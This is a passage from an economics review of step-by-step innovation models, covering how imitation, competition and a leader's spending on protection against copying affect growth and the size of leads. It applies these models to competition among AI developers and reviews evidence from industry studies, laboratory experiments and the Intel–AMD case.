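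Growth peaks when the imitation rate, h, is slightly above 1, where copying provides more than four-fifths of the follower's catch-up rate. These figures depend on the profits and costs in the example and are not estimates for any real industry. If research were four times as expensive, all the research rates and the growth-maximizing imitation rate would fall by roughly half.

The example also treats copying as free, whereas an AI developer that trains on a rival's outputs has to pay for the queries and the training. With h at 1, the industry grows about 25 percent faster than without imitation and spends about 57 percent less on research. If copying were expensive, some of those savings would disappear, and followers might copy less than the technology allowed.

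### How competition changes the result

The escape-competition effect is the extra research that level rivals do when competition makes being level unprofitable. In *Competition and Innovation* (2005), Aghion, Bloom and colleagues isolate this effect by holding a leader's profit fixed and varying how well level firms can collude. Each level firm earns half of a leader's profit if they collude fully and nothing if they don't collude at all.

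In the worked example with h at 0.5, cutting the profit of level firms from 0.5 to 0 raises each one's effort from 0.59 to 0.97. It lowers the follower's effort from 0.49 to 0.28, because drawing level is then worth less. The next table shows the combined effect on growth per unit of step size.

| Yearly profit of each level firm | Growth when h = 0 | Growth when h = 0.5 | Growth when h = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
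| 0.5 (full collusion) | 0.514 | 0.538 | 0.503 |
| 0.2 | 0.481 | 0.562 | 0.601 |
| 0 (no collusion) | 0.459 | 0.557 | 0.632 |

Without imitation, more competition slows growth at every level of competition, because the industry spends most of its time with one firm ahead and a follower that has little incentive to catch up. When h is 1, copying brings the follower level even without its own effort, so competition mainly makes level firms work harder. At intermediate values of h, growth can first rise and then fall as competition increases, forming an inverted U. If interest is negligible and the leader's profit and β are both 1, the 2005 formula gives an inverted U when h is between about 0.2 and 0.66.

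Imitation and competition therefore work best together in this example. The risk of being copied weakens a developer's incentive to innovate, but it does so less when the developer would earn very little without innovating. The same is true of the 2001 model in general. When Aghion and colleagues varied both the imitation rate and the intensity of competition, growth was always fastest with the most intense competition possible and limits on copying. They concluded that competition policy and patent policy may complement each other.

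### Does a little imitation always help?

Aghion and colleagues prove that a small amount of imitation always raises growth when a firm can lead by at most one step. They also solve the case where leads can grow without limit but each step is tiny. Leaders and level firms then do about the same amount of research, because each further step is worth about as much as the last. A follower's research effort rises in proportion to how far behind it is, because one success closes the whole gap.

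When steps are tiny, being level still helps growth, but only because two firms are then advancing the technology instead of one. Without imitation, firms are level about 41 percent of the time, unless their products are perfect substitutes. Raising this to 100 percent would speed up growth by at most about 42 percent if effort stayed the same. But effort is inversely proportional to the interest rate plus the imitation rate (r + h), so when interest is 3 percent, an imitation rate of 3 percent a year halves effort. Enough imitation can reduce growth almost to zero.

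"Competition, Imitation and Growth with Step-by-Step Innovation" solves the model by computer for steps of intermediate size. It sets interest at 3 percent, the step at 1.135 and β at 0.8. Without imitation, these values give growth of 2 percent a year and research spending of 2.5 percent of national income, averaged over all degrees of competition. This is roughly what the United States had after the Second World War. The paper also tries step sizes from 1.03 to 4 and other interest rates and research costs. In most cases, a little imitation raised growth. A lot of imitation always lowered it, because when any lead disappears almost at once, leading, being level and following all become worth the same.

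The exceptions arise when products are very close substitutes and steps are not too large. Even a little imitation can then lower growth. This is partly because leaders in the full model keep doing research, so technology also advances while the firms are unequal, and there is less to gain from bringing them level. The exceptions may matter for AI, since many customers can easily switch between similar AI models. But it is hard to tell whether the industry is one of them, because nobody has measured the size of a step in AI in the economic model's terms.

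If catching up becomes harder the further behind a follower is, leaders and level firms work harder to build a lead that will be difficult to close, and followers work less. The industry is then level less often, so a rise in imitation is more likely to increase growth. The main results still hold, with minor changes, if a successful follower moves slightly ahead of the leader instead of exactly level.

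Another version lets a leader shelve an innovation, leaving it unused so that its rival cannot learn from it. The follower can then catch up only with the best technology the leader has put into use. An AI developer does something similar when it keeps its best model unreleased. Computer solutions show that shelving can be a leader's best choice, but never when its latest innovation is only one step ahead of the follower. Allowing shelving didn't change the overall conclusions in the cases Aghion and colleagues examined.

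The model has only two firms, which also limits how well it applies to AI. In a 1991 model by Mookherjee and Ray, which Aghion and colleagues cite, one dominant firm faces a group of smaller competitors that gradually receive its technology. When the technology spreads faster, the dominant firm may innovate sooner to stay ahead of the group. An AI leader with several fast followers might do the same, provided it can keep each new lead long enough to profit from it.

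A leader that could pay to lower the imitation rate would prefer the rate that is best for its own profits, which may not be the rate that makes the industry grow fastest.

### Evidence from industries

Economists have tested the model mainly by studying competition, which is easier to measure than imitation. In a 2005 study, Aghion and colleagues used data from 1973 to 1994 on 311 firms listed on the London Stock Exchange, in 17 industries. Grouping the firms by industry and year gave them 354 observations. They measured innovation by the average number of US patents per firm, giving more weight to patents that later patents cited often. They measured competition as 1 minus the average profit margin, after allowing for the cost of capital, so a value of 1 means that prices just cover costs.

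The estimates form an inverted U that peaks at about 0.947, or a profit margin of a little over 5 percent, close to the middle of the sample. According to the preferred estimates, an industry with a 10 percent margin would have about 36 percent fewer patents than one at the peak, and an industry with no margin would have about 44 percent fewer. These comparisons adjust for permanent differences between industries and for changes that affected all industries in a given year.

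Innovation can change competition, for example when a successful inventor drives out its rivals. The study therefore also used policy changes that affected competition for reasons other than innovation, including the privatizations of the Thatcher years, the European single market and actions by Britain's Monopolies and Mergers Commission. The curve barely changed. Measuring innovation by research spending instead of patents also gave an inverted U, but the sample was much smaller and the estimates were not statistically significant.

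Two further results are closer to a test of the mechanism. In industries with more competition, firms were on average further behind the most productive firm. This fits the model, in which competition drives level firms apart and discourages followers from closing the gap. Industries in which firms were closer together had more patents at every level of competition and a steeper inverted U. The statistical support for the difference in steepness is moderate. The two terms that measure it are significant together (chance alone would produce such a result about 2 percent of the time), but neither is significant individually.

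Later tests of the inverted U have had mixed results. Correa, in *Innovation and competition* (2012), used the same data and found a break in the early 1980s, around the time the United States created a specialized court for patent appeals. More competition went with more innovation before 1983, but Correa found no relationship between them from 1983 to 1994. This seriously challenges the inverted U, because a curve that appears only when two different periods are combined may reflect a change in patent law more than the way firms compete.

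*Competition and Innovation* (Hashmi, 2013) studied listed US manufacturing firms and found that innovation fell slightly as competition increased. To separate cause from effect, Hashmi used exchange rate movements, which change how much foreign competition an industry faces. A modified version of the step-by-step model can explain both the American and British results if British firms were technologically closer together than American ones, and Hashmi found support for this in the data. This explanation fits the worked example, where competition speeds up growth when copying keeps the firms close and slows it when they are usually far apart. But Hashmi acknowledges that differences in the data and samples could explain the two results.

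Aghion and Howitt shared half of the 2025 economics prize for their work on growth through creative destruction, as the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences announced in *The Prize in Economic Sciences 2025* (2025). Soon afterwards, the statistician Andrew Gelman reanalysed the British data in *Reanalysis of that Nobel prizewinning study of patents and innovation* (2025). He objected, among other things, that the original method, Poisson regression, assumes that the counts' variance equals their average, while these patent figures vary much more. He fitted a simple curve without adjusting for industry, and correcting the problem raised the margin of error on the term that makes the curve bend from 29 to 95, against an estimate of −88. On that basis, the data could not show an inverted U.

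The pattern returned when Gelman adjusted for differences between industries. He then fitted two joined lines whose slopes could each be positive or negative, so that the method would not force the curve to turn down. All 4,000 of his simulated estimates still sloped downward at high levels of competition. The published version, *Reconsidering of "Competition and Innovation"* (Gelman, 2025), puts the probability of a rise followed by a fall at over 99 percent. This figure assumes that the curve has the same shape in every industry, from furniture to computers. That assumption is hard to defend if the step-by-step model is right, because the model predicts different curves for industries with different rates of imitation. Gelman also doubts that patents measure innovation well, and he did not test whether competition takes more than a year to affect it.

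Griffith, who co-wrote the 2005 study, and Van Reenen review the literature in *Product Market Competition, Creative Destruction and Innovation* (2021) and judge that the inverted U has held up reasonably well. They list supporting results from South Africa, Switzerland, the Netherlands and France, and conflicting ones from Sweden and Japan. In Spain, Beneito and colleagues found that innovation simply rose with competition, possibly because followers facing bankruptcy had to innovate to survive. Across the studies, the relationship between competition and innovation is more often positive than negative.

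Evidence from competition policy is thinner and divided. Griffith and Van Reenen cite a 2020 study by Watzinger and colleagues, which found that innovation increased substantially after the US government broke up the telephone company AT&T. In the same year, Kang examined all the cartels that the United States had prosecuted and found more innovation while they were operating than after the authorities ended them. Kang attributes this to collusion giving firms more money for research. The step-by-step model leaves out this effect because its firms can always pay for worthwhile research. Some AI developers depend on outside investors to pay for training, so lower profits could limit their research even when competition gives them a stronger incentive to do it.

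### Evidence from the laboratory

In real industries, competition, copying and the state of technology all change together, so their effects are hard to separate. Aghion, Bechtold and colleagues (2018) avoided this problem in *The Causal Effects of Competition on Innovation* by running two laboratory experiments. Participants acted as firms and decided how much to invest in research, and each success moved a firm's technology up one step. The experimenters set the intensity of competition directly by changing what firms earned when they were level, as in the second table above.

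Lowering the earnings of level firms made them invest significantly more, as the escape-competition effect predicts. Greater competition also reduced investment by firms that were behind. These results are stronger evidence of cause and effect than the industry studies can give, because the experimenters controlled the profits and could observe every investment. But the experimenters chose the rules to match the model. The results therefore show that people respond to these incentives roughly as the theory predicts, but they don't show whether real industries offer the same incentives.

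The experiments directly support the escape-competition effect, but neither their main comparison nor the industry studies varied the ease of copying while holding competition fixed. The claim that growth rises and then falls as copying gets easier therefore still rests mostly on the model.

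## Do leads grow or shrink when nobody can change the imitation rate?

The exact results in the last section assumed that a lead is at most one step or that a single success closes any gap. A real lead can be several steps wide, and the follower may have to close it one step at a time. The leader then adds steps at its research rate, while the follower removes them at its catch-up rate. If the imitation rate h is fixed, whether the lead grows depends on how much effort each firm puts into research at each gap size and how much of the gap one success closes.

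### Which firm works harder?

Harris and Vickers (1987), in *Racing with Uncertainty*, found that the leader works harder than the follower and that effort rises as the gap narrows. These results hold in their main model, where a single number describes the state of the race, and under certain conditions when the model tracks each firm's progress separately. Grossman and Shapiro (1987), in *Dynamic R&D Competition*, found the same pattern in a two-stage race, where the leader spends more and both firms speed up if the follower draws level.

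One reason is that a firm has more to gain from a success when it is closer to the prize. In the earlier two-stage example with a prize of $100 million, a firm working alone gains about $41 million in value by completing the first stage and about $45 million by completing the second. A firm in the second stage therefore has a stronger incentive, even if it ignores its rival.

The follower also has a reason to slow down. If it earns nothing until it draws level, a firm five steps behind has to pay for at least five successes first, and the leader may move further ahead in the meantime. When the gap becomes too large to be worth closing, the follower cuts its effort, which is called the discouragement effect. Unlike under epsilon-preemption, the follower doesn't necessarily quit, but it falls behind faster than luck alone would explain.

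Budd, Harris and Vickers (1993), in *A Model of the Evolution of Duopoly*, found more generally that the gap tends to move in the direction that raises the two firms' combined payoff. Suppose one more step ahead would add $10 million to the value of the leader's position and subtract $6 million from the follower's. If steps are small, the follower would also gain about $6 million by closing one. The leader has more to gain, so it works harder and the gap tends to widen. If the two figures were reversed, the follower would work harder and the gap would tend to narrow. The monopolist in Gilbert and Newbery's auction likewise wins because it has more to gain than its rival.

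The rivals' combined payoff is their profit minus their research costs, so a lead can grow even when a wider gap adds little profit. Rivals who are level may spend heavily to get ahead, and both can spend less once one is far in front. But costs can also favour the follower. In simulations, Budd and colleagues found that the pattern of spending and the movement of the gap can reinforce each other. In some equilibria, the follower spends more on research than the leader even though every other effect favours the leader.

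Competition can be fiercest when one firm is well ahead. Hörner (2004), in *A Perpetual Race to Stay Ahead*, studied two firms that innovate indefinitely. A firm that is far enough ahead invests to put its rival out of reach. A firm that is behind invests to regain the lead and to keep the gap from growing that large. The main value of the leader's research may therefore be its effect on the follower's effort.

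A follower can also gamble. In *Hail Mary Pass* (2023), a follower that isn't far behind stays in the contest because a risky move might let it catch up. When the outcome of that move is almost predictable, the result returns to epsilon-preemption. In *Two Ways to the Top*, the follower switches to an unconventional method once the gap is large, and a single success takes it past the leader. If that method becomes cheaper, the follower puts in more effort when it is far behind but less when it is close, because falling far behind would hurt it less.

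### One jump or one step at a time

Suppose a follower is five steps behind and has a catch-up rate of 8 percent a month. In the model of Aghion and colleagues, one success closes the whole gap, so the lead lasts 12.5 months on average whatever the leader does. If each success closes only one step, the lead lasts 5/(0.08 − x) months on average, where x is the leader's monthly research rate. This formula applies only when x is below 0.08.

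| Leader's research rate (per month) | Average life of the lead if one success closes the gap | Average life of the lead if each success closes one step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.5 months | 62.5 months |
| 4% | 12.5 months | 125 months |
| 6% | 12.5 months | 250 months |
| 10% | 12.5 months | No finite average; the follower has a 67% chance of never catching up |

Even if the leader stops completely, the follower's chance of catching up within a year is 62 percent when it can close the whole gap in one jump and only 0.3 percent when it must close the gap one step at a time.

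Copying in AI is probably closer to a single jump, because a developer that trains on a rival's outputs can query the newest model without first copying the earlier ones. Building large computing clusters and learning to run them looks more like a series of steps. In *R&D Heterogeneity and Countercyclical Productivity Dispersion*, Chen and Ming (2022) let copying move a follower forward by only one step and set a maximum gap between leader and follower. They justify the maximum by supposing that old patents expire or that a slightly better newcomer replaces a follower that has fallen too far behind.

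Firms would choose different research rates under the two rules. We can extend the worked example from the last section by letting a firm get up to two steps ahead, where it earns 1.2 a year instead of 1. Solving the value equations for both rules gives the following yearly research rates and shares of time.

| | One jump, h = 0 | One jump, h = 0.5 | One step at a time, h = 0 | One step at a time, h = 0.5 |
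|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each level firm | 1.24 | 0.84 | 2.62 | 1.23 |
| Leader, one step ahead | 0.25 | 0.20 | 2.35 | 1.13 |
| Follower, one step behind | 0.61 | 0.35 | 1.33 | 0.60 |
| Follower, two steps behind | 0.61 | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.27 |
| Share of time level | 20% | 34% | 3% | 15% |
| Share of time two steps apart | 24% | 13% | 84% | 50% |

When the follower can catch up in one jump, it is no worse off two steps behind than one, so the wider gap doesn't discourage it. A second step would raise the leader's profit by only 0.2 a year and would not make the lead any safer. The leader therefore does less than half as much research as the follower.

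When the follower must go one step at a time, its effort falls by about three-quarters as it drops from one step behind to two. The leader works almost as hard to gain the second step as the first. The extra profit is the same 0.2, but the leader mainly gains relief from competition. Without imitation, two level firms together spend 6.8 a year on research, many times their combined profit, because the winner can expect to stay ahead for a long time. Their combined spending falls to 3.6 when they are one step apart and to 0.06 when they are two steps apart.

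Raising h to 0.5 weakens this pattern. When the firms are one step apart, the leader's research rate is 1.13 and the follower's catch-up rate is 1.10, so the gap is about equally likely to widen or close. The industry still spends half its time at the maximum gap, because a follower two steps behind does little research of its own.

### When overtaking becomes too expensive

A wide lead is even safer if each further step raises the follower's costs. *Innovate to Lead or Innovate to Prevail* (Piazza and Zheng, 2019) gives the example of James Watt's 1769 patent on a separate condenser for steam engines. Other inventors improved the engine, but their versions needed Watt's condenser and did not reach the market until the patent expired.

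In this model, a follower one step behind can do research at the same cost as the leader, and it overtakes the leader if it succeeds. A follower two steps behind stops doing research because it would need too much of the leader's patented or undisclosed knowledge. The leader then stops too, because no follower is trying to overtake it. The gap returns to one step only when a patent expires or the knowledge spreads, which happens at a fixed rate τ. For a follower that has given up, τ serves as the imitation rate.

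The value of reaching safety depends on how long safety lasts. Let Π be the leader's yearly profit, r the interest rate and p the rate at which a follower one step behind overtakes. The second step then adds

pΠ/[(r + p)(r + τ)]

to the value of the leader's position. Suppose the leader earns $100 million a year, interest is 2 percent and p is 7 percent a year. A one-step lead is worth about $1.11 billion. The version of the model that Piazza and Zheng (2020) published a year later sets τ at 5 percent, to match a patent life of 20 years. At that rate, the second step adds another $1.11 billion even though yearly profit doesn't change. If knowledge spread at a rate of 100 percent a year, the second step would add only about $76 million.

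More research by leaders slows growth in this model. If followers innovate at 7 percent a year and leaders do nothing, every industry stays open to challenge and advances by 0.07 steps a year. If leaders innovate at 20 percent a year, research is much faster in the industries still open to challenge, but only a fifth of industries are open at any time, so the average falls to 0.054 steps a year. Higher profit margins can therefore reduce growth by making a secure lead more attractive. Above a certain margin, the economy always ends up in the slow-growth state.

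Piazza and Zheng also examined firms that had led one of the ten most research-intensive industries in any year between 1962 and 2018. Once a firm had more than half the market, or had led for at least ten years, its research fell as its advantage grew. This fits the model, but it doesn't show that followers had given up. A leader might also cut its research because it already had so much know-how that it needed less.

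### Leaders that coast

In Doraszelski's model, a firm with a lot of know-how from past research can reduce its current spending and still have good odds of success. The leader can cut its spending more than the follower can, so the follower usually spends more. Know-how also decays, at a rate of 20 percent a year in the main examples. Even if both firms acquired new knowledge at the same rate, the gap between them would shrink by about 18 percent over a year, because the leader would lose more know-how to decay.

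Doraszelski compares this with the race to sequence the human genome. After the company Celera Genomics entered in 1998, the publicly funded Human Genome Project sped up its work and moved its target date from 2005 to 2003. Celera started well behind but completed a draft in 2000. Because the leader sped up too, the case is better evidence against the idea that followers give up early than for the idea that leaders slow down when they are ahead.

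The follower can still be discouraged if know-how brings increasing returns, meaning that each addition raises the chance of success by more than the last. The follower then spends less than the leader at first, and spends more only once the two firms have accumulated enough knowledge. AI that speeds up AI research might produce such returns. Spending also depends on the size of the prize. In one of Doraszelski's examples, a firm cuts its spending as its rival's knowledge grows, but raises it when the prize is 100 times larger.

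Doraszelski's race ends with one discovery. *Competition Innovation and the Effect of Knowledge Accumulation* applies the same idea to firms that keep innovating and competing for customers. Leaders again invest less as their lead grows, and followers invest more as they get closer, so the lead may keep passing from one firm to another. This evidence is weaker because the paper calculates the investment each firm would settle on if the gap stayed fixed, but in the model every success changes the gap.

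Coasting and seeking a safe lead can look the same from outside because a leader far ahead does little research in both cases, but the follower behaves differently. A leader that coasts on its know-how still faces an active rival and may be caught, while one that has made overtaking too expensive can keep doing little research until its knowledge spreads.

### When does an advantage build on itself?

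A leader may also have a stronger incentive simply because it sells more. Cutting costs by $1 a unit saves $10 million for a firm that sells 10 million units, but only $4 million for one that sells 4 million. Athey and Schmutzler (2001), in *Investment and market dominance*, show that this holds in many standard models of competition, including some with more than two firms. Leaders then invest more than followers if four conditions hold:

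- A firm has less to gain from investing when its rivals invest more.
- It has less to gain when its rivals already have lower costs or better products.
- It has more to gain when its own costs are lower or its own product is better.
- Investment does not cost leaders much more than it costs followers.

A firm that invests more is guaranteed a growing market share only under further assumptions about demand, including that the market does not expand when every firm improves equally. The result is most secure when firms consider only the present or commit to their plans in advance. If firms look far ahead, other effects can reverse it. It can also fail when a leader is running out of possible improvements, or when a major invention would help a lagging firm more than an advanced one. Copying makes the fourth condition harder to meet, because followers get progress without paying the full cost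 that leaders pay.

Differences in firms' ability can matter as much as who is ahead. In Chen and Ming's model, the firm with lower research costs puts more effort into research and is likely to lead in the long run, whichever firm starts ahead. When Chen and Ming simulated a 20 percent fall in industry profits, the low-cost firm on average increased its research and the high-cost firm reduced it, which widened the gap. A fall in interest rates may also widen the gap. In *Low Interest Rates, Market Power, and Productivity Growth* (Liu, Mian and Sufi, 2019), lower rates make leaders increase their investment more than followers do, because future profits from a secure lead become more valuable.

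### Intel and AMD

*Does AMD Spur Intel to Innovate More?* (Goettler and Gordon, 2011) estimates these effects for the chipmakers Intel and AMD from 1993 to 2004, when they sold about 95 percent of the main processors in personal computers. Intel's lead in quality was moderate at first and grew large after it released the Pentium. AMD narrowed the gap with its K6 processor in 1997 and matched Intel in 2000 with the Athlon. The two firms licensed much of their technology to each other, and Goettler and Gordon assume that such spillovers made innovation easier for whichever firm was behind.

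Goettler and Gordon fitted a model to processor prices, quality, sales and research spending, then used it to simulate the market without AMD. In the simulation, Intel innovated 4.2 percent faster as a monopolist, but prices were 50 percent higher and consumers were worse off by $12 billion a year. Intel innovated faster because processors last for years, so a monopolist has to compete with the chips it has already sold. Higher margins also make it more profitable to persuade owners to upgrade.

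This reason doesn't apply well to AI services, because customers pay for them continuously. Goettler and Gordon also found that a monopolist would innovate more slowly than the two rivals if new customers arrived fast enough, because upgrades would then matter less.

Their results on spillovers are more relevant to a lead in AI. Without spillovers, the weaker firm in the model falls so far behind that it gives up. Reducing spillovers speeds up innovation as long as the weaker firm never gives up. Two firms innovate faster than a monopolist when spillovers are moderate, but more slowly when they are absent or large. These results come from simulations of an estimated model, because the data contain no period in which AMD disappeared or the licensing stopped.

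### Evidence from experiments

In laboratory races, followers mostly get discouraged. In *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, participants invested most when they were tied, less when they led and least when they were behind. Those who started behind were less likely to win. But spillovers in one round raised investment in the next, so learning from a rival did not simply replace a participant's own effort.

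*Understanding Perpetual R&D Races* (Breitmoser, Tan and Zizzo, 2008) reports experiments on contests with no fixed end. The theory predicts that small changes in the experiment's settings will determine whether competition continues or one side becomes an entrenched leader. Participants responded much less to the settings than predicted, and most versions of the experiment moved towards entrenched leadership. This result supports the discouragement effect but conflicts with the industry studies cited earlier, in which trailing firms tried to catch up. Firms in those industries may have had ways to learn or take risks that the experiments left out.

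### Conditions for growing and shrinking leads

Several of the conditions below usually apply at once, and they can pull in opposite directions.

| | Leads tend to grow when | Leads tend to shrink when |
|---|---|---|
| Catch-up | Each success closes one step | One success closes the whole gap |
| Imitation | Copying is slow compared with the leader's research | Copying is fast, even if the follower does little research |
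| Follower's costs | They rise with the gap | They stay the same, or a risky method offers a way past |
| Combined payoff | It rises as the gap widens | It is highest when the firms are close |
| Know-how | It brings increasing returns | It decays, or lets the leader cut its effort |
| Gain from an improvement | It is larger for the firm that sells more | It is larger for the firm that is behind |
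| Research ability | The leader has lower research costs | The follower has lower research costs |
| Interest rates | They are low, so a secure lead is worth more | They are high, so a secure lead is worth less |

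## What changes when the leader can pay to slow imitation?

In the models so far, the imitation rate is fixed. If a leader can spend money to lower it, for example on secrecy or lawsuits, that spending is called imitation-reducing investment, or protection for short. The follower can respond by doing more of its own research, and a longer-lasting lead is worth more effort to win.

The example below lets the leader pay to slow imitation in the one-step model of Aghion and colleagues, where the leader is never more than one step ahead and does no research. This illustration uses their published equations, but its result is not from their paper.

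### How much protection the leader buys

Let H be the imitation rate when the leader does nothing. The leader can cut it by m, leaving a rate of h = H − m, at a cost of km²/2 a year. The number k sets how expensive protection is, and doubling the cut quadruples the cost. The leader pays only while it leads, and copying returns to its old rate if the payments stop. The value of leading, V₁, then satisfies:

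rV₁ = π₁ − (y₁ + H − m)(V₁ − V₀) − km²/2

If the follower draws level, the leader loses V₁ − V₀. Each unit of m lowers the yearly chance of this loss by one unit, so it is worth V₁ − V₀ a year. The cost of a further unit is km. The leader keeps adding protection until the two are equal, or until no copying is left:

m = (V₁ − V₀)/k, up to a maximum of H

The same difference in value determines how much research firms do when they are level, with x₀ = (V₁ − V₀)/β. The amount a firm would pay to gain a lead therefore rises and falls with the amount it would pay to keep one. As long as some copying remains, m = βx₀/k.

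Subtracting the level firm's equation from the leader's works as it did before, and the follower's research again cancels out. The only new term is the leader's net gain from protection, m(V₁ − V₀) − km²/2, which equals β²x₀²/(2k). Writing G for the extra profit from moving ahead, π₁ − π₀, gives:

(1 − β/k)x₀²/2 + (r + H)x₀ = G/β

If protection is infinitely expensive, β/k is zero and the equation reduces to the earlier one. If k equals β, the squared term disappears and x₀ is G/[β(r + H)]. If the leader stops all copying, m equals H and the equation becomes x₀²/2 + rx₀ = (G − kH²/2)/β. The follower's equation stays the same except that the imitation rate is now H − m.

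The table uses the interest rate, research cost and profits of the earlier worked example, with H at 1.

| | No protection | k = 1 | k = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remaining imitation rate (per year) | 1 | 0.24 | 0 |
| Leader's yearly spending on protection | 0 | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| Effort of each level firm | 0.59 | 0.76 | 1.00 |
| Follower's own effort | 0.21 | 0.39 | 0.53 |
| Follower's catch-up rate | 1.21 | 0.63 | 0.53 |
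| Average life of a lead (years) | 0.82 | 1.58 | 1.88 |
| Share of time level | 51% | 29% | 21% |
| Growth per unit of step size | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.42 |

With k at 1, the leader spends 29 percent of its profit on protection, which makes its lead last nearly twice as long. Firms that are level do more research because a lead is worth more. Growth still falls by about a quarter, because the follower takes longer to catch up and the best technology doesn't improve in the meantime. The loss would probably be smaller in a model where leaders also do research.

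The cost of protection also slows growth. If a law cut the imitation rate to 0.24 at no cost to anyone, growth would be 0.52. Growth is only 0.45 when the leader has to pay, because the expense makes leading less attractive, so level firms try less hard to take the lead.

When copying is very easy to begin with, protection can speed up growth instead. Suppose H is 5 and k is 0.02, so stopping all copying again costs 0.25 a year. Protection then raises growth from 0.29 to 0.42, because without it a lead would last about ten weeks and hardly be worth winning.

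### Why followers do more of their own research

When k is 1, the leader cuts the imitation rate by 0.76. The follower responds by raising its own research rate by 0.18, which makes up for a little under a quarter of the lost copying. When k is 0.5, the follower makes up for nearly a third. Without the follower's response, the lead would last 2.2 years instead of 1.6 when k is 1, and 4.7 years instead of 1.9 when k is 0.5.

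The follower's effort rises mostly because it can no longer rely on copying to catch up. When copying is easy, a follower that does no research will probably draw level within a year or so, and doing research only brings that date forward a little. Without copying, it stays behind until its research succeeds. With k at 1, this change alone would raise the follower's effort from 0.21 to 0.36. The rest of the increase, to 0.39, occurs because drawing level becomes more valuable, as it gives the follower a chance to take a lead that it could then protect.

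A follower can replace copying in this way only if it has the people, equipment and money, as the example assumes. An AI developer that copies because it is short of chips would replace less of its copying.

The two firms also choose at the same time, so the leader takes the follower's research as given. A leader that publicly committed to a level of protection would account for the extra research this provokes from the follower, so it would buy less protection.

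### How competition and easy copying affect the choice

In this example, a leader with k at 1 stops all copying if H is below about 0.87, but protects itself less as copying gets easier beyond that point. It cuts the rate by 0.76 when H is 1, by 0.39 when H is 2 and by only 0.16 when H is 5. The copying that remains makes the lead less valuable, and so less worth protecting.

This result assumes that cutting the rate from 5 to 4 costs as much as cutting it from 1 to 0. If equal percentage cuts cost the same instead, and stopping all copying always cost 0.5 a year, a leader facing an H of 2 would stop all of it. The first assumption probably fits reviewing suspicious customers one by one better, and the second fits a single technical barrier that blocks most copying.

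The next table shows the effect of competition by varying the profit of level firms while keeping the leader's profit and H at 1.

| Yearly profit of each level firm | Growth with no protection | Cut in imitation when k = 1 | Growth when k = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (full collusion) | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.49 |
| 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.45 |
| 0 (no collusion) | 0.63 | 0.95 | 0.34 |

Competition speeds up growth when the imitation rate is fixed at 1, but slows it when the leader can buy protection at this price. Fiercer competition lowers profits when firms are level, so the leader has more to lose from being caught and pays to stop nearly all copying. Firms are then rarely level, which is when competition would encourage research. If protection is four times as expensive, competition speeds up growth again, from 0.50 with full collusion to 0.59 with none. The earlier conclusion that competition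 and copying work well together therefore holds only if leaders cannot cheaply prevent copying.

The firms themselves may not benefit from being able to buy protection. In the first table's example, a leader's position is worth 5.57 without protection, 4.57 with k at 1 and 4.36 with k at 0.5. The positions of level firms and followers lose value too. Once ahead, a firm gains by protecting its lead, but the prospect of a protected lead makes level firms spend more to win it. Across these three cases, level firms' combined research spending rises from 0.35 a year to 0.58 and then 1.00, while their combined profit stays at 0.4. Even if protection were free, a leader's position would be worth 5.41, still less than without protection. Both firms would gain from an agreement never to protect a lead, but each would want to break it as soon as it got ahead.

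### Protection that obstructs research as well

A follower in this example can get around the leader's protection by doing its own research. Some kinds of protection make that research harder too. For instance, a firm might take out extra patents around its main invention so that rivals have to find a more expensive route.

Dinopoulos and Şener (2007), in *New Directions in Schumpeterian Growth Theory*, describe a model by Dinopoulos and Syropoulos in which one incumbent in each industry sells the best product and challengers try to invent a better one. The incumbent spends money on rent protection, meaning anything that prolongs its monopoly profits, such as trade secrecy, lawsuits or a product design that reveals little. The chance of a successful invention each year is the number of researchers divided by the difficulty of research, and difficulty rises in proportion to rent protection.

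Suppose an economy has 3,000 researchers and 1,000 people working on rent protection, and each industry has a 10 percent chance of an invention each year. The chance stays at 10 percent if both groups double, but falls to 5 percent if only the protection workers double.

The model was meant to explain why productivity in several advanced countries has not grown any faster even though the number of researchers has risen enormously. Rent protection could be the reason, if incumbents' defences have grown as fast as challengers' research. Dinopoulos and Şener also suggest that research may get harder as the easier discoveries run out, or that researchers may be spread over more and more products. The pattern alone is therefore weak evidence of how much protection matters.

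In this model, protection slows growth by making each researcher less productive. In the one-step example, it slows growth by keeping firms from drawing level, but here firms are never level because a successful challenger replaces the incumbent at once. In the version Dinopoulos and Şener present, only specialists such as lawyers can do protection work, and they are a fixed share of the population. Incumbents that want more protection can only bid up the specialists' pay, whereas the leader in the one-step example can buy as much as it is willing to pay for.

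Haruyama (2006), in *An Inverted U Relationship between Competition and Innovation*, solves a simpler version in which the incumbent chooses how many workers to employ on protection. Suppose that, without protection, each $1 million a year challengers spend on research gives them a 0.5 percent chance of success per year. Suppose also that each $1 million a year the incumbent spends on protection lowers that chance by about 5 percent of its current level, and that the interest rate is 5 percent.

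| Incumbent's yearly profit before protection | Spending on protection | Spending on research by challengers | Yearly rate of innovation |
|---|---|---|---|
| $60 million | $16.8 million | $20 million | 4.3% |
| $30 million | 0 | $20 million | 10% |
| $20 million | 0 | $10 million | 5% |

When competition lowers the profit from $60 million to $30 million, the incumbent stops protecting itself and the same research succeeds more than twice as often. If profits fall further, the incumbent has no protection left to cut, and challengers do less research because the prize is smaller. Innovation therefore rises and then falls as competition increases, even without an escape-competition effect.

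In the one-step example, by contrast, competition makes the leader buy more protection, because it lowers what the leader would earn if a rival caught up but not what it earns while ahead. Haruyama's incumbent has less to protect because its own profit has fallen. Haruyama's case is closer to AI if a price war hurts every developer, including the one with the best model, while the one-step case is closer if it mainly hurts developers whose models are no better than their rivals'.

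### Do leaders that protect themselves do less research?

Grossmann and Steger (2007), in *Anti-Competitive Conduct, In-House R&D, and Growth*, find that protection and research can reinforce each other, even though money spent on lawyers and security is not available for research. In their model, an established firm can improve its product and can also raise new rivals' cost of entering its market, for example by lobbying or by making its products incompatible with theirs. Rivals enter until the profit from entering just covers that cost.

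An example shows why the two go together. Suppose no one would pay more than $12 for a unit of any firm's product, and the price falls by $1 for every million units the firms sell in total. Production costs nothing, and each firm chooses how much to sell.

| | Entry costs $1 million | Entry costs $4 million |
|---|---|---|
| Number of entrants | 10 | 4 |
| Established firm's profit | $1 million | $4 million |
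| Entrants after it improves its product to $14 | 8 | 3 |
| Its profit after the improvement | $9 million | $16 million |
| Gain from the improvement | $8 million | $12 million |

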